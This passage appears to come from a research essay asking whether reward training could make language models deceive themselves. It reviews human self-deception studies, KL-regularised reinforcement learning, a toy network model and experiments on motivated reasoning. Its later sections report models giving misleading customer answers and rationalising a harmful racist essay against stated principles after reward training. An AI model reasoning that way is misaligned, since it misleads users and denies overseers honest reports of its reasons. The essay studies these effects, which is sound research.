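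Mele explains the difference by how much a person would lose from each of two possible errors, believing *p* when it is false and believing not-*p* when *p* is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Josh, who hopes that exploited farmers did not produce his favourite chocolate. If he wrongly believes that they did, he gives up a great pleasure for nothing, whereas he thinks he would lose little by wrongly believing that they didn't. He therefore demands much more evidence to believe that they did than to believe that they didn't.

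Suppose, with invented numbers, that wrongly believing the bad news would do Josh 9 units of harm and wrongly believing the good news would do him 1. If the chance that the bad news is true is *t*, believing the good news has an expected harm of *t* × 1, and believing the bad news has an expected harm of (1 − *t*) × 9. Believing the good news has the lower expected harm until *t* reaches 0.9. Now suppose that Josh takes a job promoting fair trade, where a mistake about his own chocolate would ruin his credibility. If the two harms swap, believing the good news has the lower expected harm only while *t* is below 0.1. His hope is as strong as before, but he now gives up the belief on much weaker evidence.

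Josh doesn't have to calculate any of this or intend to deceive himself. He only has to need more evidence to accept one conclusion than to accept its opposite. Bermúdez objects that people often avoid self-deception even when the consequences favour it. Defenders of the account reply that it is unreasonable to expect a prediction for every case, because nobody has a complete theory of how beliefs form.

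Other critics say Mele's account leaves out the tension they see in self-deception. In one example, Ellen insists she is doing well in biology, but she never looks at her test results, she hurries away from her teacher, and an email headed "your class performance" fills her with dread. These critics think her behaviour shows that she knows she is failing. Mele answers that suspecting it would have the same effects, since someone who thinks there is a serious chance of bad news has reason enough to avoid the email.

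If Mele is right, when a person avoids evidence, that is only a weak sign that they secretly know the truth. The same would be true of a model that declined to look something up.

### How far a wish can bend the evidence

One of Mele's main pieces of evidence is a 1987 study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. She gave 75 women and 86 men an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of fibrocystic disease, and that advanced stages of the disease were linked to breast cancer. The readers then rated how convinced they were on a six-point scale. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were significantly less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article didn't threaten, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light ones. When Kunda described the hazard as fairly modest, women who consumed a lot of caffeine were as convinced as women who consumed little.

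Mele suggests that the wish may have led the threatened women to search harder for flaws in the article or to read it less carefully. Either way, they would not have had to find it convincing first and then talk themselves out of it.

In a review three years later, Kunda argued that plausibility limits motivated reasoning. People reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that seems reasonable to them, and they usually feel that they are being objective. A heavy coffee drinker might decide that one article isn't enough to prove that coffee is linked to the disease, but would struggle to believe that coffee prevents it.

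Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, predicted that people deceive themselves only when a situation is vague enough for them to see their deliberate actions as something they merely observed about themselves. In their four experiments, which used a dot-tracking task, self-deception appeared only when the feedback was vague.

One objection to this kind of evidence is that people with different experiences can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same article. A woman who has drunk a lot of coffee for years without falling ill has some evidence that isn't in the article. Kunda's milder version of the article doesn't fully answer this objection, because the woman's good health is stronger evidence against a serious hazard than against a slight one.

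The same objection applies to surveys in which most people rate themselves above average. In one survey of a million American high school seniors, 70% rated their leadership ability above average and 2% rated it below. But Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) point out in *Deception and Self-Deception* that an easy task can make people overrate themselves without any wishful thinking, because almost everyone gets encouraging feedback and may reasonably take it as a sign of being better than others. To isolate the effect of a motive, researchers have to give it to only some people, chosen at random. The studies that do this best test whether people distort their own beliefs when they want to persuade someone else.

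### Kurzban's objection: no single self

The psychologist Robert Kurzban objects to the idea of self-deception itself. He holds that the mind consists of many specialised systems, or modules, which share only some of their information. In a well-known visual illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. People who have measured the lines and know they are equal still see one as longer. Their visual system and their reasoning represent the lines differently, without any deception.

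Kurzban thinks that much of what people call self-deception works in a similar way. One system might keep an accurate estimate of someone's health and use it to decide when to rest, while the system that handles conversation uses a more optimistic one. He compares the second system to a press secretary, who can defend the government more easily without knowing everything it does. Neither system is "the self", so there is no self that deceives or is deceived. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes a similar objection in Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, where he calls the concept of self-deception misleading.

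If Kurzban is right, the static paradox disappears, because different systems in one mind can hold contradictory beliefs without any one system holding both. When a language model's layers represent conflicting claims about a phone, it would be better to ask which representation guides each answer than what the model believes.

Kurzban's argument is mainly about what to call the phenomenon. It doesn't change the fact that the estimates people use in conversation flatter them more often than chance would predict. Separate modules explain how this is possible, but not why the errors tend to be flattering.

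### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Shifty eyes, sweaty palms or a croaky voice may give away a conscious liar, but someone who believes the falsehood has no lie to reveal. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) developed the idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* and added two advantages. Self-deceivers avoid the mental effort of maintaining a lie, and people punish them less if the falsehood is discovered.

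A simple calculation shows when this would pay. Suppose that a car dealer tells a buyer that a failing gearbox is sound. The buyer catches the lie with probability *q*, and being caught costs the dealer *F*, so the lie costs *qF* on average. If the dealer sincerely believes that the gearbox is sound, the buyer catches the falsehood with a lower probability, *q′*. But the dealer also loses *k* from acting on the false belief, perhaps by driving the car home and breaking down. The sincere falsehood therefore costs *q′F* + *k*. The profit from the sale is the same either way, so self-deception pays when

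*q′F* + *k* < *qF*, or *k* < (*q* − *q′*)*F*

With *q* = 0.3, *q′* = 0.05 and *F* = 10, the dealer loses 3 on average by lying and 0.5 + *k* by sincerely stating the falsehood. Self-deception is therefore better for the dealer when *k* is below 2.5. The formula and numbers are illustrative and don't come from von Hippel and Trivers, but their other two advantages are easy to add. If buyers punish a sincere dealer by only 4 instead of 10, the limit on *k* rises to 2.8. If lying also takes mental effort equivalent to a loss of 0.5, the limit rises to 3.3.

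Under this formula, one of the critics' strongest objections is that people are poor at detecting lies. If buyers caught only one lie in ten (*q* = 0.1), self-deception would be worthwhile only when *k* was below 0.5.

Another objection concerns the idea that self-deceivers may keep the truth unconsciously, which von Hippel and Trivers accept. Unconscious knowledge could protect the dealer from some of the loss *k*, because part of the dealer's mind would still know not to trust the gearbox. But Mele pointed out that an unconscious true belief might produce telltale signs, such as the skin responses that Gur and Sackeim took as evidence of one. If those signs raised *q′* to 0.2, the limit on *k* would fall to 1. A dealer who had lost the truth entirely would be harder to catch but more likely to trust the gearbox and break down.

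A third objection, from Ryan McKay and Drazen Prelec, is that a dealer who disregards the truth when talking to buyers would do just as well as a self-deceived one, and could still use accurate information about the car in private. If indifference gave off no more signs than sincere belief, it would cost only *q′F*, which is always less than *q′F* + *k*. So the formula can show why self-deception beats lying, but not why it beats indifference, unless believing a claim makes someone more persuasive than not caring whether it is true.

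Critics also doubt that self-deception evolved for this purpose. Some evidence suggests that people trust strong self-deceivers less than they trust others, and in many cases the self-deceiver is the only person deceived. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen regards self-deception as a by-product of other features of the mind. Experiments can still test the hypothesis, which predicts that people who expect to persuade someone will shift their own beliefs and become more convincing as a result.

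### Experiments on persuasion

Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, gave people a persuasive task and measured how they gathered information and how convincing they were. Scientific American describes an experiment in which 306 online participants wrote about a fictional man named Mark and could earn a bonus if their writing was effective. The researchers told some to make Mark seem likable, others to make him seem unlikable, and the rest to convey whatever impression they formed. Participants first watched short videos of Mark and could stop at any break. Some saw good behaviour first, such as recycling or returning a wallet, and then bad behaviour, such as catcalling or punching a friend. Others saw the bad behaviour first.

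People who had to make Mark likable stopped sooner if they saw the good videos first. They also came to like him more, and other participants found their essays more convincing. Something similar happened in reverse among those who had to make him unlikable.

This fits a biased process better than a deliberate plan. No participant had to know that Mark was bad and suppress that knowledge, because those who stopped early never saw most of the bad videos. Mele's fourth condition can also fail in such a case, since someone who has seen mostly good behaviour has evidence that favours Mark. The bias lies in the decision to stop looking. The link between liking Mark and writing convincingly is less secure. Participants who liked him more might have written better because they had fewer awkward facts to work around.

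In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele designed an experiment that could separate these effects. They gave 288 people a 15-puzzle intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. Half then learned that they would each meet four "employers" face to face and could earn €15 by convincing the employers that they had scored in the top two of their group. The others heard nothing about the meetings. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, under a payment rule that made an honest answer the most profitable.

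The true average chance was 50%. People who didn't know about the meetings put their own chance at 57.8% on average, and those who did put theirs at 62.0%. This 4.2-point gap was barely significant (*p* = 0.049), and was not significant without one person in the uninformed group who had answered 5%. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with 400 new participants, the gap was 6.4 points (*p* = 0.006), so the effect doesn't depend on that one answer.

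Schwardmann and van der Weele then tested whether confidence made people more persuasive. Confident people might be convincing for other reasons, such as good looks, so they used random signals to shift contestants' confidence. A computer showed each contestant a ball from an urn. The urn for people in the top two held 15 black balls and 5 red ones, and the other urn held the reverse. Most contestants saw the color that matched their rank, but some saw the other color by chance and became more or less confident as a result.

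Each contestant then spoke a single sentence to each employer, stating the probability that they had been in the top two. An extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employer's estimate by about 0.32 points. About half of this effect came from the number contestants announced and the rest from how they came across. The second half is the best evidence that belief helps persuasion in ways that words alone don't, and the case against simple indifference depends on that claim. The gain from self-deception was still small, since a 4.2-point rise in confidence multiplied by 0.32 raises an employer's estimate by only about 1.3 points on a 100-point scale.

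In the 2017 working paper on the same experiment, Schwardmann and van der Weele show that most contestants also lied, announcing a higher probability than they had privately reported. Self-deception therefore accounted for only part of the exaggeration. The researchers also taught some employers to spot signs of lying, since believing one's own claim should matter more when the listener is better at detecting lies. By chance, very few contestants in those sessions received misleading feedback, so the results can't show whether belief mattered more there.

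In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign each debater to argue for or against a motion. Debaters came to hold factual beliefs that suited their side and became more confident in their position. In an earlier version of the paper, Schwardmann and colleagues also report that debaters' attitudes shifted. Because sides were assigned at random, differences in prior beliefs can't explain the result, which answers the main objection to Kunda's study and to the surveys of overconfidence.

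The effects were smaller than in the laboratory, but they persisted after the debaters had exchanged arguments with the other side for an hour, and even when accurate answers paid ten times as much. If the debaters had only been reporting loyal answers that they didn't believe, the higher payment should have changed some of those answers.

These experiments show that wanting to persuade someone can shift a person's sincere beliefs. In the laboratory, beliefs shifted by a few points on a probability scale, among people who already had some reason for confidence. None of the experiments made people certain of something they had clearly known to be false, and the limits described by Kunda and by Sloman and colleagues suggest this would be much harder.

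### Which accounts need an intention to deceive

The traditional account, Davidson's divided mind and the case of Ike, who forgets his intention, all require someone who knows the truth and sets out to replace it with a false belief. A training process can't do this, because it has no view about phones and no aim of misleading the model. Developers who reward customer satisfaction usually don't intend the model to believe anything false either.

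Self-deception requires only a motive that biases how someone handles evidence in Mele's account, and only mental systems that hold different information in Kurzban's. Von Hippel and Trivers hypothesize that people have the capacity for self-deception because it helps them persuade others, which doesn't require anyone to plan its use. A person may still do many things on purpose, such as looking for faults in an unwelcome report, without intending to deceive themselves. In the persuasion experiments, participants intended to convince other people, and their own beliefs shifted in the process.

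These accounts can describe a process without intentions, but some fit a language model better than others. The self-deceived shop chatbot holds a false belief about the phone, which meets Mele's first condition, and the product table counts against that belief, which meets the fourth. A biased process caused the belief, so the chatbot plausibly meets the third condition too.

The second condition is harder because it requires a motive. If training has given the chatbot something like a goal of pleasing customers, and that goal distorts how it reads the table, the parallel with Don and Sid is close. If training has simply strengthened whatever produced a "yes", the motive lies outside the chatbot, and natural selection is a better comparison. Selection can favour a false belief because of its effects, even though the animal never wanted to hold it.

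Mele's fifth and sixth conditions, conscious doubt and mistaken trust in one's own reasoning, assume a kind of reflection that a chatbot may not have. A chatbot that doesn't meet them could still be self-deceived, because Mele's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. But calling it self-deceived would then rely on a looser idea of self-deception, in which a biased process produces a false belief because that belief is rewarded.

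## How reward could reach what a model holds true

If a language model deceives itself, its training on reward is the biased process that produces the false belief. For the most common form of that training, a formula gives the answers the model should end up writing. The formula doesn't cover beliefs, so further theory has to explain when a change in answers would also change what the model holds true.

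### What reward does to the answers

Plain reinforcement learning raises the average reward and does nothing else. If a "yes" always pleases the shop's customers, the best-scoring chatbot says yes every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain how developers avoid it. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

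average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. The best new probabilities are

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the product table shows that a phone lacks 5G, and the chatbot would still answer "yes, it has 5G" with probability 0.10. A yes earns a reward of 1, a no earns 0, and β is 0.3. Since exp(1/0.3) is about 28, yes gets a weight of 0.10 × 28 = 2.8, and no keeps a weight of 0.90. The new probability of a yes is 2.8/(2.8 + 0.90), or about 0.76. With a stronger penalty, β = 1, it would be only about 0.23. An answer that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero no matter how large the reward is.

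*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof, which rewrites the quantity being maximised as β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and the one the formula describes. Training can't change the first term, and the divergence is smallest when the two models match. In the example, after the penalty, leaving the chatbot alone scores 0.10, making it always say yes scores 0.31, and making it say yes with the formula's probability of 0.76 scores 0.39.

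Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. On this reading, a pleased customer counts as much as a clue that is 28 times more likely if "yes" is the right thing to write than if it isn't. But the clue is about which answer scores well, not about the phone. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from people's preferences or an automatic correctness check.

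Real training may not reach this optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance.

The formula also applies to whole texts, so it doesn't show where in the network a change occurs. The chatbot could reach 0.76 by leaning towards yes whatever is in the table, by misreading the table, or by representing the phone as a 5G phone. These three changes would have different effects on the stock report. Both answers get the same reward there, so the formula leaves their probabilities unchanged, and a chatbot trained to the exact optimum on every kind of prompt would still write a correct report. But developers train on only some prompts, and the penalty applies only to those. A false belief that spread to the stock report would therefore be a side effect of training on customers'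 questions.

### The same formula in models of wishful thinking

Economists have applied this formula directly to beliefs. Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, model people who enjoy looking forward to good outcomes and so gain from thinking them likely. A belief costs more the further it lies from what an objective observer would believe, and KL divergence again measures the distance. The best belief is

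chosen probability = objective probability × exp(θ × utility) ÷ *Z*

with θ in the place of 1/β. In one of their examples, a person can do a task now at a cost of 1 or wait. After waiting, the person is equally likely to be free, when the task costs ½, or busy, when it costs 2. Waiting costs 1.25 on average, so an objective person acts now. With θ = 1, a wishful thinker puts the chance of being free at 82%, expects waiting to cost 0.77, and puts the task off.

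Caplin and Leahy don't model how people come to hold wishful beliefs. They show that a wishful thinker makes the same choices as someone with accurate beliefs and different preferences, so telling them apart takes data on beliefs as well as choices. Similarly, we can't tell from a shop chatbot's sales talk alone whether it believes its claims or is lying.

In a second version of the model, the penalty for self-deception applies to misreading new information. The wishful thinker exaggerates the chance that a signal came from a good state of the world, then combines it with earlier beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability. This resembles a chatbot that misreads the table and reasons correctly from the misreading, whereas the first version resembles one with a new belief about the phone. A person who was already certain does not misread the signal, because they have nothing to gain from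 doing so.

Reinforcement learning theorists found a related problem when they recast decision-making as inference. An algorithm can assume that an agent does well and infer what must have happened. Exact inference makes rewarding actions more probable, but it also makes favourable responses from the world more probable. For a gamble with a 10% chance of paying 1, again with a setting of 0.3, the algorithm gives the win a probability of 0.76 and values the gamble at 0.39, when it is worth 0.10. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes the resulting agent as optimistic, because it assumes an unrealistic degree of control. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism an artefact and gives the usual correction, which is to adjust only the action probabilities and keep the world's behaviour at its true probabilities.

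Trained self-deception would be a failure of this kind, in which a bias meant for the chatbot's answers changes its beliefs about the phones. The designer of a planning algorithm can specify which quantities are choices and which are facts, but a language model's weights have no such labels.

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2004) also lets people gain from pleasant expectations, but without the exponential formula. In its model, beliefs maximise a person's average wellbeing over time, and the only limit on them is that false beliefs lead to worse decisions. Starting from accurate beliefs, a little optimism brings an immediate gain that is much larger than the initial loss from slightly worse decisions. If no decision depended on a belief, nothing in the model would keep it from reaching certainty. A chatbot's belief about a phone could be similarly unconstrained if training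 tested it only in conversations with customers.

In *Bayes or Pascal?*, Rigoli (2026) proposes a two-stage process. The mind first unconsciously estimates how likely each hypothesis is, then adopts as its conscious belief the one with the highest expected value. The second stage is the same weighing of possible errors that made Josh slow to believe the bad news about his chocolate. In this model, the mind still holds the accurate estimate from the first stage somewhere. Rigoli acknowledges that researchers still dispute how much, if at all, motivation contributes to belief.

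Wishful-thinking models have had some success with real data. Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026), in *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*, found that the same analysts, covering the same firms, underreacted when forecasting earnings and overreacted when forecasting capital spending. A wishful-thinking model can produce both patterns by varying one number, the penalty for distorting a belief. This supports the model as a description of how people forecast, but it isn't evidence about what reward does to a network.

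### A network with three adjustable numbers

A very small network can show when reward would leave a representation of the truth alone and when it would damage it. The network is invented for illustration and comes from no published experiment. Let *s* be +1 for a phone with 5G and −1 for one without, with equal numbers of each. The network computes a truth signal and then an answer:

*t* = *w* × *s*

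P(yes) = σ(*v* × *t* + *c*)

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), which turns any number into a probability. The weight *w* sets how strongly the network represents the truth, *v* sets how much the answer depends on that representation, and *c* is a bias towards yes. At the start *w* = 1, *v* = 2 and *c* = 0, so the network outputs yes for 88% of phones with 5G and 12% of those without.

Suppose training rewards every yes with 1 and every no with 0. The gradient on each number is the rate at which the average reward rises as that number increases, and training moves each number in the direction of its gradient. At the start, the gradient is 0.105 on *c* and zero on *v* and *w*. Raising *v* or *w* would make a yes more likely for phones with 5G and less likely for the others by the same amount, so the effects cancel. So training moves only the bias, *c*, and the model retains the truth.

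Once the bias has grown, the truth signal starts to shrink. If *c* is 1 and the other two numbers stay as they were, the network outputs yes for 95% of phones with 5G, which leaves little reward to gain there, and for 27% of the rest. The truth signal keeps that second figure low, which reduces reward. The gradients on *c*, *v* and *w* become 0.121, −0.076 and −0.151.

If all three numbers train together from the start in very small steps, *w* falls to about 0.5 by the time *c* reaches 1, and to about 0.08 by the time *c* reaches 2. At that point the network answers yes for 87% of phones without 5G and 89% of phones with it. The AUROC of a probe that reads *t* with random noise of standard deviation 0.5 would fall from nearly 1 to about 0.59, because *t* would hold little information about which phones have 5G.

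But the signal never reverses. When *w* reaches zero, both kinds of phone get the same answer, and the gradients on *v* and *w* are also zero. If a large step took *w* below zero, the gradient would push it back up.

*w* fades here because it started smaller than *v*. In very small steps, *v*² − *w*² stays at its starting value of 3, so *v* can't fall below about 1.73. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) describes the general form of this conservation law for networks with linear layers under idealised training. If *w* had started at 2 and *v* at 1, the truth signal would have survived but the answer would have stopped relying on it, so the model would have become indifferent to the truth without losing it.

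The penalty for moving away from the starting model preserves the signal, at least if training reaches the optimum. With β = 0.3, the formula adds 1/0.3, or 3.33, to *v* × *t* + *c* for both kinds of phone. The network can match that exactly by raising *c* to 3.33 and returning *v* and *w* to their starting values.

**A second task that uses the truth.** Suppose the network also writes the stock report, listing a phone with probability σ(2*t*), and earns 1 for each phone it lists or omits correctly. With *c* at 1, customers' questions pull *w* down at a rate of 0.151 and the stock report pulls it up at 0.210. If *w* dropped to 0.3, the downward pull would be 0.100 and the upward pull 0.458. The truth signal may dip for a while, but the stock report's pull gets stronger as the signal weakens, so the signal can't fade away, even if the network doesn't use it in its sales talk.

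**A reward for inverted answers.** Suppose the network earns reward only for wrong answers, a yes about phones without 5G and a no about phones with it. If *v* stays at 2, the answer keeps depending on the signal *t* in the same way. The gradient on *w* is −0.210 at the start and −0.5 when *w* reaches zero, so *w* becomes negative and *t* is wrong for every phone. If *v* can change too, whichever of the two weights started smaller flips, and a flipped *v* would give a network that lies.

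A reversed signal is a false belief only because a positive *t* still means 5G in the stock report. If the meaning of *t* flipped for every output that uses it, the network would only have changed its notation. If the stock report were also rewarded for accuracy during the same training, its initial pull on *w* would be 0.210, exactly enough to cancel the pull from rewarding inverted answers. Jayabahu's game also rewards some true answers, which similarly favors a model that keeps the truth.

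Real customers mostly reward a yes and have no interest in inverted answers. This can still produce a false belief if the network has a bias *b* before its truth signal *t*, so that *t* = *w* × *s* + *b*. When every yes earns reward, the gradient on *b* starts at 0.210, twice the gradient on *c*. Once *b* passes 1, with *w* still at 1, phones without 5G have a positive *t*, and the stock report lists them. The network then represents the falsehood as true. Because *t* is still higher for phones that really have 5G, a probe's AUROC would stay at 1 even though it would misclassify phones without 5G.

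Training on the stock report counteracts this, but not at first. When *b* is zero, the report exerts no pull on it, much as a little optimism does almost no harm in Brunnermeier and Parker's model. When *b* reaches 1 and *c* is still zero, the upward pull from customers is 0.268 and the downward pull from the report is 0.232. If *c* has also grown to 1, the upward pull is only 0.203, so the belief starts to recover.

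| Reward | Other conditions | Truth signal |
|---|---|---|
| Every yes | Only the final bias has moved | Retained |
| Every yes | All three numbers train, *w* starts smaller than *v* | Fades, close to lost |
| Every yes | All three numbers train, *w* starts larger than *v* | Retained, but the answer stops using it |
| Every yes | Another rewarded task needs accurate facts | Retained |
| Every yes | A bias ahead of the signal, and no other task in training | Marks phones without 5G as having it |
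| Inverted answers | The answer keeps reading the signal the same way | Reversed |

### How far real models resemble the small one

Two studies show that training biases alone can achieve much of what reward training does. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze all the weights of four language models and used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train only one added vector per layer. One small Qwen model's accuracy on school-level problems rose from under 1% to 74%, compared with 79% when all the weights could change. For a Llama model that already followed instructions, both methods reached 87%. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that, in image generators, reinforcement learning on such vectors alone produced larger gains than reinforcement learning on the whole model.

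So a solution that changes only biases often exists, but ordinary training may not find it, and such a solution could still change beliefs. Sinii and colleagues added a vector at the end of every layer, so some came early enough to act like *b* and others late enough to act like *c*. Both studies also rewarded correct or well-made outputs, which doesn't push a model to abandon the truth.

Another difference is that a real model represents truth because doing so has been useful. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that representing truth helps a model predict text. In a collection of news articles, they found that two statements from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were scattered at random. A model that recognises one claim as false can therefore expect more of them.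 They also trained a one-layer network on sequences that paired two subjects with their attributes, either both correct or both random. The network first memorised the facts and only later learned to separate true sequences from false ones.

The separation sometimes appeared even when every training sequence was true. But when the network could also learn which tokens to attend to, it soon attended only to the current one and lost access to whether the earlier statement was true. By analogy, a language model might stop tracking whether a phone has 5G if the answer never depended on it. Ravfogel and colleagues trained their network on prediction without any reward, so their result only suggests what reward might do.

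*General agents need world models* gives a theoretical counterpart to the effect of the stock report. It proves that any agent that does well enough at a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. A chatbot trained on many tasks that depend on facts about phones should likewise be unlikely to lose those facts, though the theorem covers how an environment changes from one state to the next, and a product table doesn't change. The theorem also gives no guarantee for an agent trained on one narrow task. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* describes a dispute between the view that maximising reward is enough to produce a good internal model and the view that reward keeps only what the agent needs to choose its actions.

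### Motivated reasoning as misapplied reinforcement learning

Some writers explain human motivated reasoning in a similar way, as reward training a part of the mind that ought to learn from the facts. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of a person mauled in Lion Country. Ordinary reinforcement learning should make that person less likely to go there again. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant, so if the visual cortex learned from pleasure and pain in the same way, it would learn not to recognise lions, and the person would be eaten. Alexander concludes that the parts of the brain that work out what is true must learn differently from the parts that choose actions.

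Someone who suspects that their taxes are overdue may dread opening their accounts and feel relief when they avoid it. Alexander guesses that the brain handles unfamiliar matters like taxes partly with circuits that reward can train and partly with circuits that it can't. If reward fully controlled how people think about their taxes, they could convince themselves that they had paid. Even 5% control could teach them not to check.

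Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* collects several objections from readers. One is that reinforcement learning compares the actions available in a situation. If there is a lion, running away is better than staying, so the lion's unpleasantness is no reason to stop seeing it. When the situation is uncertain, the best policy depends on accurate probabilities, so reward should favour accurate perception. Other readers argued that being eaten is far worse than being frightened, and that people make mistakes about taxes and politics because the consequences come late or never.

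Alexander replied with the case of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day and never sells. A green arrow feels good, a red one feels bad, and misreading an arrow has no later penalty. Yet the investor doesn't start seeing red arrows as green. Perhaps reward can't change vision at all, or perhaps it can only change vision broadly, so that learning to misread the arrow would damage the rest of the investor's vision. The second explanation resembles the case of the stock report in the small network, where other uses of a signal keep it accurate.

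The objections about the consequences of false beliefs hardly apply to a shop chatbot. Liang and colleagues' simulated customers gave their feedback before any purchase could turn out badly, so bad outcomes could not lower the chatbot's reward.

In *Valence & Beliefs*, Steven Byrnes argues instead that people's beliefs change only through prediction errors, so a person who would love to find a wallet full of cash still sees that it is empty. Reward affects beliefs indirectly, by training people's choices, which determine what evidence they meet. Someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can search for news stories about violent socialists and read fifty of them, and ordinary learning will produce a sincere belief. Byrnes expects less of this where mistakes quickly hurt the person who makes them, as with forgetting an umbrella. Byrnes thinks future AI systems will probably have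 motivated reasoning too, though it may not matter much. As a remedy, a reply to the post suggests rewarding AI systems for doing well in forecasting tournaments, so that the reward itself favours accurate beliefs.

Language models fit neither account neatly. Reward training adjusts the same weights that learned from prediction error in pretraining, and it can change any part of the network that developers haven't frozen. Unless developers mix in further prediction of ordinary text, the correction that Byrnes relies on in the wallet example also stops. Reward can still affect what the model holds true indirectly, because a model in reward training learns from text it wrote itself.

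### Two conjectures

That last point leads to a conjecture about models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose the chatbot writes that the table is probably out of date, that the maker's recent phones all support 5G, and that this one therefore does too. If the customer is pleased, reward training makes the argument more likely as well as the answer, because the formula applies to the complete text. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* relates this training to supervised training on examples weighted by their reward. In the example with β = 0.3, each rewarded text would count about 28 times as much as an unrewarded one. Over many conversations, the chatbot would in effect be trained on thousands of short documents arguing that the phone has 5G, and training on documents that treat a false claim as fact can make models believe it.

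This might not happen. The chatbot already assigned these arguments fairly high probability when it wrote them, so each one might teach it less than an unfamiliar document would. The arguments also occur only in conversations with customers, so the chatbot might learn them only as a way of talking to customers. An experiment could test this by rewarding two copies of a model for the same false answers, letting only one write out its reasoning, and then comparing their stock reports.

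The other conjecture is that penalising a model only for statements it represents as false might favour self-deception over lying, because falsehoods it holds true would go unpunished. The risk of being caught may have had the same effect in people.

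## Motivated reasoning in the text a model writes

If reward biases the reasoning a model writes before it answers, the bias may show in the text, as in the shop chatbot's argument that its product table was out of date. Anyone could read that argument, but it is harder to tell from it what the chatbot holds true.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) made an early comparison with human self-deception, which it suggested "may have begun to emerge" in models' written reasoning. The paper relied on experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues. When (a) was the right option in every worked example in a prompt, a model would produce a convoluted argument that (a) was also the answer to the next question. In another experiment, models had to say which of two people was committing a crime. Their explanations cited behaviour, such as fidgeting or asking about prices, but their guesses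 depended on the characters' race and gender.

Reasoning like this is unfaithful, meaning it leaves out what actually drove the answer. Park and colleagues accept that such a system may not "know" that it is misleading anyone. Neither experiment rewarded the model for its conclusion, so they give no evidence of a motive like that in human self-deception.

### Reasoning towards a rewarded answer

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, rewarded a model for one conclusion and then told it to follow principles that favoured the opposite one. They expected motivated reasoning, which stresses the support for a wanted conclusion and plays down the objections. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, because a model could accurately describe how it reached an answer even if its reasoning was biased from the start. Such a model might sincerely believe its own distorted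 argument, which would come close to trained self-deception.

The experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, trained separately on five tasks. In one, it earned reward for complying with harmful requests. Two others offered a choice between a safe option and a risky one, with reward for the safe option in one task and the risky option in the other. The last two offered a choice between a payoff now and a larger one later, again with opposite rewards.

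In each of ten rounds of training, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, each with its reasoning first and then an answer. The researchers then adjusted the weights to favour the highest-scoring response over the lowest-scoring one. They penalised badly formatted responses but did not directly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning. Even so, training on whole responses could reinforce the arguments along with the answers.

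Howe and Carroll then tested the model on about 60 new prompts per task, adding written principles opposed to its training. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and less in all five tasks. It often interpreted them as permitting the behavior it had been trained toward. In one case, it argued that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism. In another, the model chose an immediate payoff even though the principles called for the greatest long-term benefit. It cited a principle about helpfulness in support and played down the larger sum because it "may not even need it in a year".

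A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, measured the change by rating the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). It was told to look for signs such as logical jumps and vague statements. The average rating rose steadily over the ten rounds.

One of the researchers checked the ratings by scoring 50 random examples from the eighth round of a single task. The researcher's score matched the original rating exactly in 27 cases and was within one point of it in 46. In one case, one score was 1 and the other was 5. Howe and Carroll then merged the scores into two groups, 1–2 and 3–5, and calculated a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 means the raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. This is good agreement, but the check covers only one of the five tasks and was done by someone who helped to run the study.

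Gemini had seen the principles when it rated the arguments, so it may have judged an argument more harshly partly because it ended in disobedience. The ratings rose as the model followed the principles less, which would happen whether the model's reasoning was getting worse or Gemini was reacting to the outcome.

The paired tasks are stronger evidence that reward biased the reasoning. Given the same kinds of choice but opposite rewards, the model defended opposite options. If the model had only become worse at reasoning, its mistakes wouldn't have favoured whichever option had earned reward.

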